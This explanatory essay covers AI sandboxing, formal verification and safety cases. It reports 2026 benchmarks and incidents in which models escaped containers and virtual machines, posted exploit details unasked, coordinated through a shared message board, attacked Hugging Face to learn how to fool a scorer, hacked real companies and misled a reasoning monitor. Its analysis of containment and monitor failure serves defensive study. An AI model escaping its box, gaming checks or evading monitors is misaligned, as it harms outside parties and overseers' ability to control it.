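Some researchers want AI safety to rely much more on proofs. *Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that people could control machines far more capable than themselves by requiring proof that the machines and their hardware meet specifications, since even a superintelligent system can't do something mathematically impossible. An AI could do the hard work of finding a proof, and people could check it with a simple program they trust.

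In 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It needs a world model that describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Some versions would give a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

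Andrew Dickson replied the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. To prove that a new molecule won't hurt anyone, researchers would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of the people exposed to it, and they have neither. Dickson also argued that people would have to keep inspecting a physical AI system, because they couldn't just download a guarantee about it and check that.

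Dickson's objection is strongest against attempts to prove that an AI's effects on the world will be harmless. It is weaker against a proof about a box, because engineers design the box and can keep it simple. The seL4 proofs show that such a proof is possible for a kernel. Proving that a kernel keeps two programs apart doesn't require a model of human biology, though the proof holds only if the chip behaves as its manual describes.

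Proving a box's code correct moves the doubt from the code to the model used in the proof and how well that model matches the real machine. This can greatly reduce the overall risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a box has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in its code and a separate 2% chance of a serious mismatch in its hardware or settings. The chance of at least one is about 12%. If a proof cuts the chance of a code flaw to 0.01%, the total falls to about 2%. Nearly all of that is the chance of a mismatch, so a second proof about the same code would make almost no difference.

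The remaining doubt is also easier to investigate. As the seL4 developers say, a complete list of assumptions lets reviewers concentrate on a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. They can inspect a chip's supply chain, test the start-up code or look for timing signals. The argument doubt that remains is mostly about whether the list is complete, which a machine can't check because it can check only what someone has written down.

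These checks also go out of date at different rates. A proof about a piece of code stays valid until the code changes. An inspection of the machine's settings may be out of date after the next repair, so a developer who verifies a kernel once might have to repeat the inspection every week.

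## What have tests and incidents shown about real boxes?

A proof covers a box as engineers described it, which may differ from the box an AI system actually runs in. Much more evidence about real boxes became public in 2026. Researchers told models to break out of sandboxes and counted how often they succeeded, and several AI companies disclosed that their models had reached real outside systems during tests.

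### Containers with a hole in them

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models can get out of a container. A container is a popular kind of sandbox that gives a program its own files and tools but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 containers, each with a known weakness. They tell the model to escape and read a file outside the container, but don't tell it what the weakness is. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that gets out of the container is still confined by the virtual machine.

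Some of the weaknesses are wrong settings or excessive permissions, and others are flaws in the software that runs containers or in the core of the operating system. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve it, and two other experts checked the ratings. A task at level 1 or 2 would take a professional less than half an hour.

In the first results, from March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their runs. They did well at levels 1 and 2, escaped in 40% of runs at level 3, and never escaped at levels 4 and 5. Many runs cost about a dollar. The newer GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs. It stopped trying early in 92% of its failed runs, whereas Opus 4.5 always continued until it had used up its text allowance. Marchand and colleagues couldn't identify why GPT-5.2 escaped less often than GPT-5, but a system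 that gives up early is likely to find fewer ways out.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the allowance. The researchers therefore warn that a model's failure to escape on a small allowance doesn't rule out a weakness.

Newer models beat these results within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, escaped from every container at least once in five tries. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave the newer models 40 times the allowance. Still, a developer who had cited the zeros at levels 4 and 5 in a safety case would have had to withdraw them. Mythos Preview failed in only 14 runs, and in all 14 it had damaged the sandbox so that it stopped responding. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's work.

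These figures measure how likely a model is to find a hole that exists, but not how likely a hole is to exist. The risk of a breach depends on both, as in the earlier example of a route around a verified framework. While developing the benchmark, the researchers discovered that models had escaped through four holes the designers hadn't known about.

### An ordinary virtual machine

Marchand and colleagues advise against relying on a standard container alone, and they cite British government guidance that treats a virtual machine as the bare minimum. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test of that stronger barrier. An engineer at the company had early access to OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber and told it to break out of the kind of virtual machine the engineer would normally use to contain an agent. The engineer then improved the machine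 and let the model try again.

| State of the machine | What the agent found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As the engineer normally kept it | A flaw made public a few weeks earlier | The machine crashed during the attempt |
| After installing the updates on offer | Publicly known flaws that the updates didn't fix | Escape |
| After rebuilding key parts from the newest code | Several flaws, including three previously unknown ones | Escape |
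| Using Firecracker, a minimal design built for security | Further flaws | The machine crashed, with no escape |

The engineer counts three escapes. That includes the crash in the first row, because a little more work would probably have completed that attempt. The same attempt would have counted as a failure under the rules of SandboxEscapeBench.

The box relied on the false assumption that a fully updated machine has no publicly known holes. One faulty part was a networking component that the engineer had never heard of, so a list of possible failures would probably have missed it. Removing parts seems to have helped more than updating them. In the rebuilt machine, the agent found another unknown flaw but couldn't use it because the engineer had switched off the display.

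The test involved one machine, one tester and no defenders. The engineer restarted the machine when it crashed, whereas in real use a crash might have ended the attack. The agent could also consult outside code and research papers. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) publicised the test in September, and a reader doubted that the agent would have achieved much without outside research. That may be right, but many agents need access to outside material for their ordinary work.

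Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain a model with strong hacking skills. Its engineer recommends minimal designs, close monitoring, a limit on how long an agent can work and a fresh environment for each use. The test agent did not get out of Firecracker, but the engineer thought it might have with more time.

### Told to escape, then doing more

The April incident that prompted Blain's proposal for checking sandboxes involved an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes the incident in the model's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. The sandbox was supposed to let the model reach only a few chosen online services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

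The model got broad internet access and sent the message. The researcher, who was in a park, learned of the escape from the model's email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) covers only the posting, and excludes the escape and the email because the model had instructions to do both. This division is sensible because the escape shows what the model could do when asked, while the posting shows that it might go beyond its instructions once outside.

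The breached sandbox was separate from the machines that ran the model and held its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic says the model showed no ability to reach those weights or any internal systems during the test, so it couldn't have kept running independently of the company.

Early versions also tried to get around restrictions during ordinary internal work, when nobody had told them to escape. They searched for passwords and other credentials, and sometimes continued after a warning not to work around an obstacle. Anthropic was fairly confident that they were trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal. The company had spent 24 hours testing the model for such problems before letting staff use it as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use.

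### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox without being told to. In July 2026, they got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report trace the events back to the spring.

The models worked as agents in separate sandboxes. Many of the sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access, and most agents were supposed to be unable to communicate with one another. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. The safety of the arrangement depended on the agents using this service only for packages, and on the service having no flaw that would let them do more.

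Neither assumption held. On May 8, an agent with a task it couldn't complete offline tried to reach the internet through the service and failed. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents had reached the internet by May 26. According to OpenAI, people then had several chances to intervene.

| Warning | Response |
|---|---|
| Late May: an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
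| June 27: a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 4 and 5: heavy agent traffic knocked out the package service, and an alert followed | Staff took the service offline and closed the routes they had found, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19: an alert flagged unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

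On July 8, the day after testing resumed, agents rebuilt the message board and got back online. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI, a customer, asked the company the next day whether its own data was affected. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21, eight weeks after agents had first reached the internet.

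In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) harshly criticizes the human response, pointing out that OpenAI rebuilt the service in July without fixing a flaw in the underlying operating system that had been public for weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that developers shouldn't assume any single control is fully robust, and that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack need to be independent of one another. It also now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

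### Test machines that were online

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In August, the company found a fourth among records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar or greater severity.

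All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. The model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online. The models could therefore reach the internet without defeating a barrier.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
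|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
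| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Assumed a simulation at first, then stopped when it concluded otherwise |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the others happened in April, and Anthropic took about three months to find it. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed anything. By contrast, the public repository where Mythos 5 published its software removed it automatically within about an hour.

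Anthropic said in its July report that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since tightened its monitoring and set requirements that partners must meet before testing unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but testers had deliberately given it access, so it was not in a sealed box.

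Other companies had similar trouble. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Green notes that OpenAI also paused training of its latest internal model in September, after an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot.

### Flaws, settings and alarms

The OpenAI case shows that Raftari's division between defeated and misconfigured boundaries needs a third column, for the human response to alarms.

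| Case | Software flaw | Misconfiguration | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench | Planted by the researchers | Planted by the researchers | Not tested |
| Virtual-machine test | Main cause | Minor | Not tested |
| Mythos Preview test | Main cause, with details unpublished | None reported | Researcher learned of the escape from the model |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in the package service | Shared access that let agents exchange notes | Warnings in May and June didn't stop the activity |
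| Anthropic's four incidents | None needed to get online | Main cause | No alarm, and a review only months later |

The flaws in the engineer's virtual machine existed before the agent arrived, and the chance of a breach rose because a more capable system was looking for them. Failure models usually give each part a fixed failure rate, which suits a pump that wears out but doesn't account for this change.

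The Anthropic cases fit the standard models better. They resemble the valve left open in a reactor building, and the planners of these tests, like the Reactor Safety Study, seem to have overlooked the possibility that an opening could go undetected. A routine check before each run might have limited the exposure to hours, but it lasted until bad news from another company prompted a search.

Simple models are most likely to miss the human response, because they tend to count every detected attempt as stopped. Suppose monitoring flags 90% of attempts, but staff stop the run after only one alarm in three. The chance of stopping an attempt is then 30%. Improving the detector to 99% would raise it to 33%, while getting staff to stop the run after every alarm would raise it to 90%. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is aimed at the staff response, the weaker of the two steps in this example.

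Several of the failures also had a common cause. One package service gave many sandboxes access to the internet and a way to exchange messages, so an agent that found a new route could pass it on to the others. One partner built all four exercises in which Claude reached real systems. In either case, a model that assumes 1,000 sandboxes fail independently would give a badly wrong estimate of the risk.

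The companies had also deliberately switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, because they wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic acknowledges that testing without safeguards is safe only if the containment works. The tests without safeguards therefore relied more heavily on their boxes than ordinary use of the same models would.

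### What the models were after

In nearly all these cases, the models were trying to complete an assigned task. OpenAI's agents were working on a set of 898 hacking problems. None of the company's models had solved 198 of them, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

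The agents had worked out the expected answers within hours, but they thought the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately. Many attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The expected-value condition for probing uses the system's own beliefs, so a benefit that doesn't exist can still lead to a break-in, as it did here.

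Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. The earlier argument about copies predicted this, since failing can be worthwhile for an agent if others will use what it learns. The agents were solving different problems, but they all wanted a general way to cheat.

The behaviour also offers limited support for the instrumental convergence thesis. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. But the group's purpose was still to pass the test. Other agents refused to take part, and at least one objected to a proposed tactic because it would manipulate a real person.

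Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary under the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on one week in July and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

Training may have encouraged the probing. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which the developers had not intended.

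### Evaluators' error or misconduct?

Anthropic initially judged in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. There is a good case for this, because the evaluators told the models that they had no internet access, asked them to attack a target and didn't say which systems were off limits. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a model has some reason to treat a convincing company website as part of the exercise. A human contractor given the same false instructions might also have attacked the wrong company.

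Anthropic changed its mind in September, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* called the models' behaviour misaligned. The assessment attributes to the models both biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in a way that justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company said that in July it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

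The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system or a simulation. The copies judged that 79% came from a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1%.

The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. When they added evidence that the surroundings were real, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without this evidence. If a mistaken belief had been the only problem, correcting it should have changed the behaviour.

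When told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model did not upload by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The model seems to have tended to continue what it was already doing, which is less sinister than a hidden goal but still dangerous over a run lasting many hours.

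The other two models that Anthropic studied closely fit the first reading better, though not completely. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. It became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that it didn't have permission. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most replays, so it may have stopped only by luck.

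These findings have weaknesses. Replays start partway through a run, so the model may be continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in that run. Anthropic used AI graders for much of the analysis and was judging its own products, although METR agreed to investigate independently. The company found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they did or had pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

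The two readings concern different factors in the equation for the risk of harm. The evaluators' error made a breach almost certain, and the models' conduct made harm likely once it had happened. Anthropic believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents. Most of the damage would also have been avoided if the models had stopped at the first good evidence that a target was real. Correcting only the evaluators' error would leave models just as likely to do harm the next time a box is misconfigured, while correcting only the models' conduct would leave the machines connected to the internet.

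A model's biased reasoning can also cause a monitor to fail. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor too. A developer would have been wrong to count the model's restraint and the monitor as independent protections, since the same false claim undermined both.

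In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet.

### Why there is no failure rate

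A breach rate calculated from these cases depends heavily on which records are counted. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Adding the fourth incident and using the wider search gives seven in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The incidents are almost the same, but the rate is lower by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the second search included many records that had little to do with hacking or the internet.

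Both figures count runs in which a model harmed an outside system. Neither is a breach rate, because a machine can be online without the model noticing or acting on it. The runs also weren't independent. Four of the seven came from one exercise, and all seven from one partner's environments, so they resemble the earlier example of a wrongly wired box that leaks on every run.

The disclosed cases aren't a random sample, since a company has to notice an incident, recognise what it means and decide to publish it. Anthropic looked for its own cases because OpenAI had published one, and its first search missed an incident. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have better boxes or may not have looked.

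The cases are more useful for refuting low estimates. Suppose a reviewer thinks a box is equally likely to have a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 chance of a breach in its first year. If a breach happens that year, the higher figure becomes 100 times as likely as the lower one.

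## How much weight should a safety case put on the box?

A developer without a reliable estimate of the breach rate still has to decide whether to run a system and explain to other people why that is safe. The usual argument from a box is that the system couldn't cause serious harm from inside it, even if it tried. Much of that claim is about the box rather than the system.

### Too weak, or locked in?

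In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted arguments for the safety of AI systems into four kinds, which they illustrated with a robber who might steal a diamond. The argument could be that the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or that the head of the security company vouches for the diamond (deference). They expected developers to move through these arguments in roughly this order as systems become more powerful.

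In this scheme, an inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if someone puts the system on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A box therefore adds nothing to it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) helped to write, likewise defines inability as holding "even absent any safeguards". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses looser wording: a system can't cause serious harm even if it attempts to. A reader could easily apply that to a powerful system sealed in a box.

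The difference matters when someone moves the system or loosens its containment. Google DeepMind presented its argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro as an inability case, but part of the argument was that the model wasn't stealthy enough to get past the kind of oversight human employees face. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found that DeepMind gave no worked examples or formal analysis to show that such oversight is enough. A customer with weaker oversight couldn't simply reuse the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests that developers publish a safety case for the model alone, which customers could combine with their own controls, but says developers don't currently do this.

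Clymer and colleagues call the argument from a box an isolation argument and treat it as a kind of control argument. Its two claims are that the system can influence the world only through a few intended channels and that it can't cause an unacceptable outcome through those channels. It also depends on nobody stealing the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without the box.

To support such claims, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways the system might get round the controls and builds safe test tasks that require the same skills. The developers then train the system on human demonstrations of those tasks. If the system still fails the tasks, it is less likely to be hiding the skills. The weak point is the list. The red team knows the defences and can practise against them, but Clymer and colleagues accept that a superhuman system might think of a plan no red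 team has considered.

### A sample containment claim

Suppose a company wants a language model to repair its internal software. An invented claim about the box might begin:

*From 1 to 30 September, there is less than a 0.1% chance that this model will cause more than $10 million of damage to anyone, even if it tries.*

This means little without conditions.

| Condition | What the company commits to |
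|---|---|
| Amount of use | At most 1,000 runs, each no longer than eight hours |
| Permitted channels | Read-only software packages go in. Repaired code comes out after two engineers have reviewed it. There is no network connection. |
| Capability of the system | This version of the model, with these tools. After practising on similar tasks, it could not escape from weakened copies of the box, even with ten times its normal allowance of computing. |
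| Checks that the boundary is live | Before each run, a separate program inside the box tries to reach an outside machine. The run starts only if the attempt fails and sets off the alarm. |
| What voids the claim | A new model version, tool or permission, a missed check, unexplained network traffic, or a newly published flaw in any part of the box |
| What happens then | All runs stop until someone outside the project approves a new claim |

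Clymer and colleagues give the 0.1% figure as an example of an acceptable limit on the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose half of all breaches would cause that much damage, and the reviewed code causes none. For a job of 1,000 runs, the chance of a breach would then have to stay below 1 in 500,000 per run. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 1.5 million clean test runs. The company would have to rely mostly on the model's failure to escape from the weakened boxes, which is evidence only about this model and these weaknesses.

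Goemans and colleagues leave numerical limits out of their template because they think that nobody can yet evaluate them reliably and that a number would make a safety case look more rigorous than it is. That worry is reasonable if the number ends up in a press release. Here, though, the calculation shows how far the evidence falls short, which a phrase like "acceptable risk" would have hidden.

The live check deals with the most ordinary failure, a machine that everyone believes is offline but isn't. CoSAI (2026), a coalition that publishes guidance on AI security, recommends testing the boundary before every run and sending an alert whenever it blocks something. The check itself also needs testing, because a broken test program would fail to reach the internet and make the box look sealed. Staff could occasionally run the check in a box deliberately left open. If it still passed, they would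 know it didn't work.

The voiding conditions resemble what Goemans and colleagues call defeaters, which are reasons the evidence might not support the claim. Their template requires one plan for revising the case when circumstances change and another for taking the system offline quickly. They note that these plans could fail because harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, or because developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. Those incentives are a good reason to make the stop in the last row automatic.

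### Safe but useless?

The model in this example can do little except return code. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that any box tight enough to make a superintelligent system safe would also make it useless. Developers could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete, but then the system couldn't help cure cancer. If they open a channel wide enough for it to provide the cure, it can use the same channel to do harm.

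They also argue that developers won't use tight boxes. An AI that can read email and browse the web makes more money than one that can't, and a company that restricted its AI would lose to a more reckless competitor.

The first argument is strongest when people, like Alice, can't check the AI's output, and much weaker when that output is a ten-line repair that two engineers can read and test. A tight box can therefore be useful for modest jobs, though not for the breakthroughs that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

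Later events have supported the second argument. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, acknowledges that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By the time of writing, its developers routinely gave Claude that access.

Some writers on AI safety are more optimistic about boxes, at least for systems that learn only from restricted data. One proposal is to train a system on abstract problems in mathematics and science that reveal nothing about people, or even about the physics of our world. The developers would also remove its access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, so that it could not learn more from its surroundings than they intended. Random hardware errors would still reach the system, but proponents argue that it could learn nothing from pure noise. The system would have trouble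 manipulating its human operators because it would never have encountered the idea of a human operator.

Critics reply that the choice and format of the problems would reveal something about the people who set them, and that the approach rules out language models, which learn from human writing. They also dispute the claim that the box wouldn't reduce performance. The boxed system might do its permitted tasks as quickly as an unboxed one, but it couldn't design a better chip factory without detailed knowledge of existing factories. This approach could make a box much stronger for a system that proves theorems, but it does little for the systems that companies sell.

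### How much network access?

Anthropic takes a position between these two. It divides the risk of using an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. By its account, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while agents' greater ability and access keep raising the possible damage. If failures became half as likely while the possible damage tripled, the expected damage would rise by half. Anthropic tries to limit the damage by restricting what an agent can reach, and accepts some risk when the agent is useful enough. In April 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage for a general release.

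Network access is one example of this trade-off. Suppose the company's model attempts 1,000 repairs a month, each worth $100 if it succeeds. Many repairs need software packages that aren't in the box. The company could keep the model offline, copy common packages into the box beforehand, allow connections to an approved list of websites, or allow access to the whole internet. All the figures below are invented.

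| Access | Repairs completed | Chance of serious harm | Net value if harm costs $1 million | Net value if harm costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0.01% | $59,900 | $59,000 |
| Packages copied in beforehand | 850 | 0.02% | $84,800 | $83,000 |
| Approved websites | 930 | 0.5% | $88,000 | $43,000 |
| Open internet | 950 | 5% | $45,000 | −$405,000 |

The best choice changes from approved websites to copied packages when the possible damage rises tenfold. A more capable model could raise the damage by that much even if the network settings stayed the same. Copied packages do well in both columns because they bring information in without giving the model a live route out. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, got out through a service that fetched packages from the internet on request.

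The table does not show who benefits and who is harmed. The company gets the value of the repairs, while much of the damage might fall on strangers who never agreed to the risk. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore allow too much access.

A list of approved destinations can also allow more than the people who wrote it realise. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led Claude to send a user's files to an attacker's account at an approved service. The filter let the files through because it checked only the destination. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company now treats each entry as permission to do everything the site allows, and it checks whose account the agent is using as well as the destination.

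CoSAI makes a similar distinction between what an agent can reach and what it has the authority to do there. It cites a personal assistant that cancelled a stranger's reservation while trying to book a gym class. The assistant had legitimate access to the booking system, so stronger isolation wouldn't have prevented the cancellation. A containment claim that lists "the booking system" as a permitted channel should also specify whose bookings the agent may change.

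### Which other protections survive a breach?

A safety case can put less weight on the box if something else, such as the model's own conduct, would prevent harm after a breach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures reduced this by up to 96%. These included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report weaknesses.

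These results estimate how often a model uses a hole when one exists and using it would help. If the measures reduce that rate from 25% to 1%, that is a large improvement for a single run. But if the same hole stays open for 1,000 such independent runs, the model will almost certainly use it at least once.

Reports can help much more than the 1% suggests. Clymer and colleagues give a formula for the chance that an attempt succeeds before operators catch one:

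P(succeeds) / (P(succeeds) + P(caught))

The formula also works for reports, if staff close the hole as soon as they receive one. If each run has a 1% chance of using the hole and a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that a run uses the hole before any run reports it is 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%. The formula assumes these chances stay the same from run to run. Clymer and colleagues point out that a system might learn from failed attempts, which would make the true figure higher.

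Other protections depend on the box to different degrees.

| Protection | What remains after a breach | What could defeat it along with the box |
|---|---|---|
| The system is too weak to do serious harm | All of it | A stronger model that can both get out and do harm |
| Good conduct | Possibly most of it | A false belief that everything outside is simulated |
| Monitoring | Most of it, if it runs on separate machines | A wall that also blocks the monitor's view |
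| Human approval of each action | Little, if the system can now act without asking | Reviewers who approve everything |
| Shutdown | Nothing, for copies running elsewhere | A breach that lets the model's weights out |
| Defences at the target | All of it | The same software flaw on both sides |

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, even when the box holds. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Putting the agent in a sandbox, where it could do more without asking, cut the number of requests by 84%. The sandbox may have improved human oversight by giving people fewer requests to review.

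Containment can also interfere with monitoring. Anthropic runs another product, Cowork, in a virtual machine, and companies that tried it found that the isolation prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside. Anthropic lets them collect logs afterwards, but accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A safety case that counted both the virtual machine and the customer's usual monitoring would be counting a protection that the virtual machine had disabled.

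Sometimes only the box helps. In an internal exercise, a tester tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude a routine-looking task that included sending out secret credentials. Claude sent them in 24 out of 25 tries. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's good conduct and a monitor looking for unusual behaviour were of little use. Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped it, and so would keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. Keeping them out of reach is especially valuable because credentials that aren't in the box can't be stolen from it, even if it is breached.

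### Many boxes with a shared part

The discussion so far concerns a single box, but companies run thousands. In the OpenAI incident, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged notes through a package service they shared. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Green on the wider implications. The notes changed what other agents did, so the incident had both parts of a computer worm: a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. Green suggests that email or shared documents could carry such messages between people's personal AI assistants.

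The size of an outbreak depends heavily on how many other agents each affected agent converts. If each converts half an agent on average, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about two in total before it dies out. If each converts two, the tenth round alone adds 1,024. Testing a single agent in a single box would not show a company which of these outbreaks it faces.

For this reason, Clymer and colleagues separate the risk that one part of a system causes harm alone from the risk that several parts do so together. They admit that the second is much harder to test and suggest monitoring messages between agents and isolating any agents that start to misbehave. If the agents can write to anything they share, the sample claim has to cover all the boxes at once, so the easiest remedy is to make sure they can't.

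### When does the claim expire?

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, a safety case applies to one use in one operating environment, and its owners have to maintain it until they retire the system. A reactor's environment usually changes slowly, but a claim about an AI box can become false within weeks, even if nobody changes the box.

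In early 2026, a developer might sensibly have claimed that a model couldn't escape an ordinary virtual machine. By September, Schneier on Security said such a machine wouldn't contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Freezing the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because a newly published flaw can give an old model a way out that it couldn't have found alone.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which a developer could use to set an expiry date. Suppose the easiest hole in a box would take an expert 16 hours to find, the current model can find holes that would take an expert one hour, and that time doubles every four months. Models would reach 16 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. A developer who wanted a fourfold margin would stop relying on the box when models reached four hours, after eight months. The developer should also retest each new model, because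 progress may be less smooth than this. Results on the hardest levels of SandboxEscapeBench, for example, changed quickly.

DeepMind's published approach relied more on trust. According to *Lessons from External Review*, DeepMind assumed in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test would reach the dangerous level of ability the threshold was meant to warn of. The reviewers objected that some abilities needed for stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer was working to create abilities that it said in the safety case were missing. They wanted the developer to state which observations would invalidate the case.

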